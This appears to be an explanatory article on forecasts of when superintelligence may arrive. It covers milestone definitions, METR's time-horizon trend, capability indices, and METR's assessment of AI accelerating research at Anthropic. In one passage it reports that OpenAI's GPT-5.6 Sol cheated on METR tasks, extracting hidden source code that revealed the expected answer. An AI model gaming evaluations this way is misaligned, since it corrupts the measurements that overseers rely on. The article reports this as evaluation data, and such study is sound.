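# When superintelligence might arrive, and how beliefs about the date shape what organisations do

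## What superintelligence forecasts predict

Superintelligence is a hypothetical artificial intelligence that greatly outperforms the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Most definitions go back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His 2014 definition, repeated in Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), covers any mind that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in almost every field that matters. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it can only play chess. Researchers, AI companies, professional forecasters and governments try to estimate when someone will build superintelligence. These estimates are called timelines, and the best ones give a probability distribution over years for one clearly stated milestone.

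Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a lower bar than superintelligence. It means AI that matches humans across most cognitive work, though writers differ on how much work and which humans. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, lists eight definitions. OpenAI's charter refers to most economically valuable work. Müller and Bostrom asked experts about machines that can carry out most professions at least as well as a typical human. "Transformative AI" means AI that brings social or economic change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, whatever its skills. According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years and defines it as human-level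 cognition across a broad range of abilities. Some forecasts give no definition. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* ends its list of predictions with "AGI 2027", and Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asked how anyone will be able to score it.

### Early forecasts

The British statistician I. J. Good set out the central argument in 1965 in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. A machine that far surpassed any human at every intellectual activity would also surpass us at designing machines, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", and he thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first such machine before 2000. The argument doesn't establish how much better each successor would be or how long each round would take, and forecasters still disagree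 about both.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, popularised the idea in 1993 in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He expected humanity to have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

In "How long before superintelligence?" (1998), Bostrom tried to predict when superintelligence would arrive by estimating the computing power of the human brain. He multiplied about 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits a signal, which gave roughly 10¹⁷ operations a second. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated 10¹⁴. If computers kept improving at their usual rate, they would pass the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024. Bostrom concluded that superintelligence was likely within the first third of the 21st century,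 assuming the software would follow the hardware. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil used similar reasoning to predict human-level AI in 2029 and a "singularity" in 2045.

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) credits this tradition with a surprisingly good record, citing Moravec, Kurzweil and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind who has since 2001 given even odds of human-level AI by 2028. That verdict is somewhat early, because Legg's and Kurzweil's dates are still in the future. Good's date has passed, and Moravec first named 2010 and then moved to 2040. Müller and Bostrom also warn that predictions tend to cluster around 25 years away, whenever they are made.

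### The ladder of milestones

The early writers mostly forecast one event. The AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has largely stopped using the term AGI and instead forecasts several narrower milestones, four of which matter most here.

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) describes the lowest milestone, the Automated Coder (AC), as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A company could reach this point and still employ many engineers, since engineers and AI together may do better than either alone.

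The next stage is the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). Besides writing code, AI research requires choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results, a skill the group calls research taste. An SAR can do the coding, and its research taste matches that of a staff on which every researcher is as good as the company's best. At that point the company no longer needs human researchers, and Good's loop can run without them.

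Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) matches or beats the leading human specialists in nearly every kind of mental work, not only AI research. As a test, the AI Futures Project imagines giving the system the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, then asks whether it could fully automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States. The system would not have to do all the jobs at the same time.

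Superintelligence, or ASI, is the top rung. Here the AI's lead over the best human must be twice the best human's lead over the median professional. To make "twice" mean something, the group places everyone on a bell curve and measures ability in standard deviations:

ASI − best human = 2 × (best human − median professional)

On a scale where the median professional is at 0 and the best human is at 4, superintelligence starts at 12. Nobody could measure a 12 directly, so this definition is more useful for reasoning than as a test.

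Other writers use "superintelligence" for different levels of capability. In November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel explained why he now expects "superintelligence by 2030", but the systems he describes in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) are at least as good as the best human experts in every field, which is TED-AI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), uses the word for systems that fully automate AI research, which is one level lower. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on OpenAI's board, talks in Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026) about AI much better than humans at almost everything, which is close to the strict sense.

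Two people who name different years may not disagree, because they may be forecasting different milestones. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo gave even odds of an Automated Coder by late 2029 and of TED-AI by December 2030. The gap between milestones can be far larger. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey in which AI researchers' median was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of all occupations. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, could look like a sceptic or an alarmist depending on which of his forecasts is quoted. His median for full automation is 2040, but in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026) he gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029.

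The event a forecaster predicts can also change over the years. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) traces Kokotajlo's medians for AGI back to 2018, but the November 2020 entry is his date for a "point of no return", and the November 2023 entry is for AI that could automate 99% of fully remote jobs. The series is still informative because his median fell from about 2070 to 2027 in under five years, but small movements may come from changes in what he was predicting.

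### Capability, deployment and social effect

All four rungs describe what a system can do, possibly only in private at the company that built it. Sarma and colleagues separate this capability from two later stages: deployment, when people build it into widely used products and workflows, and social transformation, when it measurably affects productivity, jobs or national security. Computer scientists usually forecast capability, while economists usually forecast social transformation. A prediction of AGI by 2030 and a prediction of no major effect on labour until 2045 can therefore both be right.

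The delay between stages is uncertain. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. Sufficiently capable AI might also help deploy itself, which would make earlier technologies a poor guide to the delay.

Mowshowitz adds other events that people might be forecasting, including the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome, a visible AI takeover, and human extinction. These could come long after the relevant capability exists, or never. The choice of event also affects what people do. In wargames that RAND ran in 2024, participants' policy recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much lead time they thought they had.

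### When takeoff starts and how fast it goes

Takeoff is the period between AI that automates AI research and superintelligence. When it starts and how fast it goes are separate forecasts. Two people who both expect an Automated Coder in 2028 could forecast superintelligence in 2029 and 2038, because one thinks it follows in a year and the other thinks it takes ten. Evidence about coding progress won't settle their dispute, because they disagree about whether each round of improvement makes the next one quicker or good ideas run out faster than AI can find them.

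In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked separately about human-level machines and superintelligence. Their median respondent gave a 10% chance of superintelligence within two years of human-level machines and a 75% chance within thirty. In December 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave a 30% chance of going from the Automated Coder milestone to superintelligence in under a year, and a 60% chance of doing so in under three years.

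In the AI Futures Model, the group's mathematical simulation, takeoffs that start earlier tend to be faster. Kokotajlo is unsure about this link. He argues that if automation comes late, companies will already have vast amounts of computing power, and takeoff could be extremely fast.

### Medians, modes and conditions

Forecasters often boil a whole distribution down to one year, and there is more than one way to do it. Take an invented forecast for some milestone:

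| Year | Chance it arrives in that period | Chance it has arrived by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 20% |
| 2028 | 15% | 35% |
| 2029 | 12% | 47% |
| 2030 | 9% | 56% |
| 2031 | 7% | 63% |
| 2032 | 6% | 69% |
| 2033–2040 | 16% (2% a year) | 85% |
| Later or never | 15% | |

The mode is the most likely year, here 2027. The median is the date by which the chance reaches 50%, here during 2030. Both correctly summarise the same belief. The forecaster who says 2027 is the most likely year also thinks there is an 80% chance that the milestone does not arrive that year. Timelines are usually lopsided like this, because arrival cannot be much earlier than now but can be decades later, and the long tail of later dates makes the median later than the mode.

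A conditional forecast gives the chance of an event if something else is true. Suppose the table's figures are conditional on no deliberate slowdown in AI development, and the same forecaster sees a 40% chance of a slowdown that would cut the chance of arrival by the end of 2030 to 10%. The overall chance by then is 0.6 × 56% + 0.4 × 10%, or about 38%, so the median moves beyond 2030 even though the forecaster's view of the technology has not changed. Many recent forecasts are conditional in this way. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect an SAR in 2027 "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown", and Christiano's one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year applies only if development does not slow.

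Forecasters sometimes give a median year on a different kind of condition, that the milestone arrives at all, which makes the date look earlier. In the table, 85% of the probability falls by 2040, and counting only those cases moves the median from 2030 to 2029. The expert panel in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* answered a question of this kind, so its median year needs to be read together with the chance that the milestone arrives, which superforecasters (people with strong records on past questions) put at 80%.

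### The case of *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025, AI comes close to fully automating coding in early 2027, and superintelligence follows about a year later. Many readers mistook the title for a firm prediction.

The year in *AI 2027* was closer to a mode, or single most likely year, than a median. Kokotajlo's median was also 2027 when the writing began, but it had moved to 2028 by publication. Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the text, said in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and changing it would have been annoying. Other members had later medians, and Lifland's for AGI was 2031. Alexander suggested reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, with roughly a one-in-five chance that events go at least that quickly. Lifland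 later said in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast episode about the scenario, that nearly everyone on the team had seen 2027 as at or near the most likely year.

In early 2026, newspapers reported that the doomsday forecast in *AI 2027* had been pushed back. Several, including the *Guardian* and the *Independent*, compared the old mode with a new median, which made Kokotajlo's date appear to slip from 2027 to December 2030. His median had moved from 2028 to December 2030. The AI Futures Project complained about the coverage but conceded that it had not reported its old medians very prominently. The title, which names a single year, probably added to the confusion. A note added to the scenario in November 2025 had already said that 2027 was the modal year and that the authors' medians were somewhat longer.

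### Forecasts current in late 2026

| Forecaster and date | Milestone | Forecast | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, 10 November 2026 | SAR | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, 10 November 2026 | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Patel, 13 November 2026 | AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field | By 2030, plausibly in 2027 | None stated |
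| Christiano, interviewed by Patel, 16 November 2026 | Superintelligence | About 1 in 3 within a year | Development does not slow |
| Mowshowitz, 18 November 2026 | SAR | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | None stated |
| Kokotajlo, interviewed by Patel, 27 November 2026 | AI more competent than any human expert, through an intelligence explosion | Over 50% before 2029 | None stated |
| Erdil, interviewed by Patel, 27 November 2026 | The same | About 20% before 2029 | None stated |
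| Hassabis, reported by Kanchwala, October 2026 | AGI (human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities) | Two to three years | None stated |
| Expert panel of the Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | AI better than 90th-percentile professionals in non-physical work | Median 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) | The milestone arrives this century |

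## Forecasts from trends in what AI systems can do

Researchers make many forecasts of superintelligence by measuring how capable AI systems have been so far, fitting a curve and extending it to a milestone. The main difficulty is choosing what to measure. An exam stops being useful once models score close to 100%, and Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks, the standard tests for AI, often reach that point within two years of release. Test questions also leak into training data, which raises scores without raising ability. A long-running trend needs a measure with no maximum score, and one candidate is the length of the tasks AI systems can complete.

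### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's horizon is the time people need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. It measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model works. When a model succeeds at a two-hour task, it usually finishes several times faster than a person.

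*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes METR's procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. It defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. For some tasks it has no reliable human times, so it uses expert estimates. It then runs each AI model six times on every task and checks the runs for cheating.

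The next step is to fit an S-shaped curve to the model's successes and failures. In simplified form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is how long a task takes a human, h is the 50% horizon (the task length at which the model has a 50% chance of success), and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The chance of success is 80% when (t / h)^β equals 1/4, so if β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. A model with a 16-hour horizon at 50% would then have a four-hour horizon at 80%. METR then plots each model's horizon against its release date, on a scale where steady doubling looks like a straight line.

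A model's chance of success on a particular task can be far from 50%, even when the task's length matches the model's 50% horizon. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

The human times come from people new to the project, who work more slowly than someone who knows the code. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours.

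### What the trend has been

In March 2025 METR found that AI models' time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The best model it had tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from the AI company Anthropic, had a horizon of about an hour. Extending the trend implied that within five years AI would be able to do many software tasks that take people a month.

METR enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks for *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), and the number that take humans eight hours or longer rose from 14 to 31. The long-run doubling time did not change, but the recent trend became steeper.

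| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (old estimates for the earliest models) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Some of that steepening came from the choice of tasks. The new suite cut METR's estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which makes the trend line steeper even though neither model had changed. METR thinks the new suite is better but measures a slightly different mix of difficulty.

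Forecasts based on the older trend soon looked too cautious. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest 50% horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. The leading model's horizon was then about five hours. Within weeks METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast already felt much too conservative. She did not take the 12-hour estimate literally, because its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

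The next estimates were even less reliable. METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on its current tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR (2026) estimated its horizon at 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. Discarding the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, according to R&D World, and METR did not regard any of the three as a robust measurement.

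METR responded with longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) used these for an update on 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task that models can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. These figures come from The Information, as relayed by Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. If a working week is 40 hours, the result is at the 80th percentile of Cotra's forecast, with over a month of the year left.

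### Turning a doubling time into a date

The calculation needs a starting horizon, a target and a doubling time:

months needed = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ current horizon)

From a start of 16 hours in March 2026, it would take 3.4 doublings to reach a work-month of about 167 hours (10.4 times as long) and almost exactly seven to reach a work-year of about 2,000 hours (125 times as long). The table also starts from the newest estimate and treats a working week as 40 hours.

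| Start | Doubling time | Work-month | Work-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours, March 2026 | 4 months | 13.5 months (spring 2027) | 27.9 months (mid-2028) |
| 16 hours, March 2026 | 7 months | 23.7 months (early 2028) | 48.8 months (spring 2030) |
| 40 hours, November 2026 | 3.6 months | 7.4 months (mid-2027) | 20.3 months (mid-2028) |
| 40 hours, November 2026 | 7 months | 14.4 months (early 2028) | 39.5 months (early 2030) |

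Starting from March, a doubling time of seven months rather than four delays the projected date of a work-month horizon by 10 months and that of a work-year horizon by 21. Uncertainty about the starting horizon widens the range. AI would reach a work-year horizon at the end of 2027 if Mythos Preview's true horizon was 55 hours and doublings take four months, but not until autumn 2030 if it was 8.5 hours and doublings take seven months.

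Starting from 16 hours in March, doubling every four months would have given 64 hours by November, and doubling every seven months would have given 35. The November estimate of a 40-hour week is closer to the seven-month figure, but it isn't enough to determine which doubling time is right. The March figure could be off by a factor of two or three, the tasks have changed, and GPT-6 Astra came out before METR published its result.

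Errors in the estimates of how long tasks take people affect the doubling time less than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis with uncertainty in those estimates. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is 1.2 doublings, or about five months if horizons double every four months. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals, because the human times for those tasks would then be too short. This possible bias has not been tested.

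### Capabilities indices

METR tests relatively few models, and mostly on software. The research group Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. The statistical model resembles the ones examiners use to compare students who sat different papers:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is a model's capability, D is a benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch estimates all three together. Because many models take several of the same tests, capability estimates can stay on the same scale when models reach the top score on an old benchmark and a harder one replaces it.

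The essay *METR Time Horizons* uses the ECI to check METR's trend. Progress on the ECI also became about twice as fast in early 2024, which makes it less likely that the acceleration is a quirk of METR's tasks. The check is only partly independent, since AI companies put much of their effort into coding and other skills that benchmarks can score automatically.

An index point has no natural meaning, unlike an hour of human work. A higher score is good evidence that one model is better than another, but "twice as fast" only makes sense if ten points represent as much progress at the top of the scale as lower down. Estimates of the pace also depend on which models are included. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR used Anthropic's internal version of the index to estimate that the pace of progress at the company had roughly doubled. In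 *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew the graph with different sets of models and found that a one-off jump with the Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, also fitted well.

Some forecasters convert index scores into time horizons for models that METR has not tested. This fills gaps in the graph, but the converted time horizons are estimates based on other estimates.

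### Training compute and the years before 2030

Forecasters can also extrapolate from the inputs to AI development, such as computing power. The computing power that companies use to train their leading models has grown by a factor of about three to four a year, and time horizons historically grew at a similar rate. In compute-centric forecasts, forecasters assume that some amount of training computation, adjusted for better algorithms, would be enough for AGI or a similar milestone, and then estimate when companies will reach it. Sarma and colleagues put the central estimates from such models in the 2030s.

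Nobody knows how much computation superintelligence would require, so forecasters spread their probability over many orders of magnitude (factors of ten). In an invented example, the requirement is equally likely to fall anywhere in the next six orders of magnitude. If computation grows by half an order of magnitude a year, each year has about an 8% chance of reaching the requirement. If growth later slows to a tenth of an order of magnitude a year, the annual chance drops below 2%.

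The current AI scale-up can't last much beyond 2030, because continuing it would cost trillions of dollars, and chips and power are also limited. AGI will either arrive before the scale-up ends or take years of slower improvement. This is why some people inside AI companies have described their timelines as having two peaks. A forecaster can therefore think AGI is more likely to arrive in 2028 than in 2034 and still see a good chance that it comes much later.

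The argument weakens if progress depends less on computing power than it used to. In 2024 and 2025 time horizons grew about tenfold a year, while spending on computation did not speed up to match. *METR Time Horizons* credits much of the difference to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Companies could expand it quickly because it began as a small share of their training. Once it takes up a large share, it can grow only as fast as training as a whole. The essay's best guess was therefore that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, with time horizons again doubling every seven months. METR's November estimate of a doubling every 3.6 months shows no slowdown yet, though a line fitted across many models would be slow to reveal one.

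If companies can keep finding methods as productive as reinforcement learning, the chance of a breakthrough might not fall so sharply after 2030. Otherwise, there is more reason to concentrate the probability in the next few years.

### Tasks with clear scoring and ordinary work

METR's original tasks are self-contained, with instructions that specify exactly what counts as success and a program that checks the result. Real jobs are messier. METR found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when people judge the whole piece of work instead of relying on an automatic test. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* disputes the popular reading of the trend, that longer horizons mean AI will soon replace a large share of knowledge workers.

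The clearest evidence of a gap comes from AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives data on how its own researchers use agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the agents finished 46% of delegated research tasks that take humans two to four hours. That is close to a 50% time horizon of a few hours, when the same horizon measured on METR's tasks was about a working week.

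Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports that for the same models at 80% success, the horizons forecasters derived from the ECI were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. By Naam's reconstruction, the best model's 80% horizon should have been 26.7 hours at the start of September. OpenAI's central estimate from real work was about 12 minutes.

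A constant gap would delay the dates without changing the trend. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so the delay would be about 18 months at the newest rate. Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict. A growing gap would be a more serious problem for forecasters, but four months at one company is not much data. The 80% figures also depend on which tasks researchers delegate. If more than one request in five is impossible as posed, no model can reach 80%. Naam lists this as an objection to the analysis, along with the possibility that Anthropic is far ahead of the companies that published data.

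METR has responded to concerns about realism by pointing to other fields, where it found similar exponential trends at very different levels, and by building harder tests. In MirrorCode, a test METR made with Epoch AI, agents recreate complex programs without seeing the source code. METR reports in its *Progress Report* (2026) that agents can complete versions of this task that would take humans weeks. Sarma and colleagues had named autonomous multiweek software projects as a sign that forecasters should revise the assumptions behind longer timelines, and AI has arguably reached that point for work that is easy to check.

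Tasks that require judgment are harder for AI systems. In one of METR's new tasks, models designed AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored the designs considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. These results matter for the Superhuman AI Researcher milestone, which requires research taste. An extrapolation from software tasks could correctly predict when AI will write all the code but be wrong by years about when it will choose the right experiments.

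### Whether growth is faster than exponential

A straight line on METR's graph means that each doubling takes as long as the last. Some forecasters think the doublings will get shorter. One reason is that people can work on projects of almost any length, so an AI that matched them at everything would have no finite horizon. Steady exponential growth would never reach that point, so the curve must bend upwards if AI is ever to match humans fully. Another reason is that AI may speed up the research that produces better AI.

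The forecast date depends heavily on how quickly the doubling time shrinks. Suppose the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings would then fit into 3.6 ÷ 0.1 = 36 months, so the horizon would become infinite in late 2029. If each took 20% less time, the total would be 18 months and the date would be spring 2028. The measurements are too noisy to tell 10% from 20%, so the forecast depends largely on the forecaster's prior beliefs.

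METR found that an exponential fitted the time-horizon data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a fixed date. Horizons have doubled faster since. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. Growth may be continually accelerating, or it may have sped up just once in 2024, when the use of reinforcement learning grew rapidly. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025, but GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours.

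Readers of *METR Time Horizons* also thought that the 80% horizon had returned to its older, slower trend after o3, an OpenAI model from April 2025, while the 50% horizon kept rising quickly. Some suspected that noise had inflated the recent 50% figures. METR considers the two trends very similar, and there are too few models in dispute to tell who is right.

Measuring tasks by how long they take humans may also distort the trend. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that every tenfold increase in human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Two-minute tasks were almost as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks, but difficulty rose steadily above 30 minutes. Raising a model's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours. GPT-4's horizon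 was about four minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was about an hour, so models passed through the easier range between 2023 and early 2025, and some of the fast growth in those years probably comes from the way tasks are measured. This can't explain why horizons have kept growing quickly since then.

### From a long horizon to superintelligence

No point on METR's graph corresponds to superintelligence, because the graph compares AI with skilled contractors rather than with the best human in each field. Human completion times also can't measure the difficulty of a task that no human can complete. A horizon of one work-year would show that AI can finish certain long software projects about half the time, but not whether the same system could run a company or find a new direction in physics.

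Forecasters reply that they only need the trend to estimate when AI can take over AI research, after which separate arguments about takeoff apply. The AI Futures Project has called METR's suite the best available benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI, and its model uses time horizons to help estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive. Extrapolating only to that point is more modest, but forecasters must still decide what time horizon is long enough. Raising the requirement from a work-month to a work-year adds 3.6 doublings, which take 13 months at the newest rate and 25 months at the old one.

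There is little evidence for any particular threshold. *METR Time Horizons* guessed that AI companies would be able to double the speed of their research once horizons reached around six months. In October 2026, METR estimated, with wide uncertainty, that the pace of progress at Anthropic had already doubled, although the best measured horizons were nearer to a week.

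## Measurements of how far AI speeds up AI research

Most people who expect superintelligence within a few years expect AI to do much of the work of building it. Past trends in AI progress mostly reflect the speed of human researchers. If AI is already making research much faster, the loop that I. J. Good described may have begun, and progress could soon be faster than those trends suggest. If the speedup stays small, the trends are a better guide, and superintelligence could be much further away.

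In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Whitfill and Cunningham (2026) model this loop. Its most uncertain link is how much faster algorithms would improve if AI became more capable. An acceleration could stall for lack of data, or of computing power for training and experiments. Whitfill and Cunningham did not find the evidence for any of these limits overwhelming, and they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Experts were already divided in July 2025, when Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held the workshop behind its report *When AI Builds AI*. Some observers saw AI's growing role in research as a sign that full automation was coming, while others saw a mundane extension of existing software tools.

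Published figures now range from a slowdown to a twelvefold speedup, partly because they measure different things. Uplift is how many times faster people work with AI than without it. Research as a whole speeds up by less than that, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. How fast models improve depends on both research and the computing power used to train them. A company with an uplift of four could therefore have a much smaller increase in how fast its models improve.

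### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR made the most direct measurement of this pace by working inside Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with staff equal to about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The data included scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. It did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems, as Lorica points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

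According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR concluded on 5 November that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. This was the judgment of most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's capabilities index.

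| What METR compared | Pace since October 2025, relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

Anthropic progressed at 1.9 times the old pace, making nearly two years of progress in one. METR gives two possible explanations for the lower figure across all developers. The index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would overstate the company's acceleration. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make the comparison misleading.

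The result also depends on unreleased models, without which the estimate was about 1.7, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could show a single jump with Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace, but thinks the unreleased models rule this out. dprkay's alternative fit combines a jump with a steeper slope and falls between the two readings.

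METR guessed that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times its earlier rate. METR was substantially uncertain about this estimate and thought that other factors probably contributed to the first speedup in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation.

Training compute is only part of what a company uses, however. Researchers also run many experiments that never become products. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that once AI made researchers faster, Anthropic had a strong incentive to give them more computing power for experiments. The argument uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

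software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If labour and compute both grow by the same factor, compute accounts for 45% of the growth on a logarithmic scale. With this included, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below half. Whether that contradicts METR depends on whether Anthropic would have bought the extra compute without AI that could use it. If not, AI indirectly caused that part of the acceleration too. The distinction matters for forecasting because AI can make researchers faster without new data centres, but running more experiments eventually requires more chips.

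### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this was to protect confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR was free to state its overall conclusions and disclose which ones depended on redacted material. It warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

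Outsiders can test released models and recalculate part of the index, but they cannot check the scores of unreleased models or METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, and Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding too.

An earlier episode shows how much the redactions can matter. Anthropic said in its public Risk Report in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company had become less confident in that statement because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below a twofold speedup. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that a speedup above twofold was plausible. According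 to Brinsa, METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97 times. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

There is some reason to trust METR's reading of evidence that nobody else can see. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so it was not simply confirming its own forecast. Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. But METR studied only one company, and nobody has published a comparable assessment of OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

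### Randomised trials with software developers

METR's assessment compares Anthropic with its own past, when much besides AI was different. A randomised trial avoids this problem. In early 2025 METR asked experienced open-source developers to list tasks from their own projects, then randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

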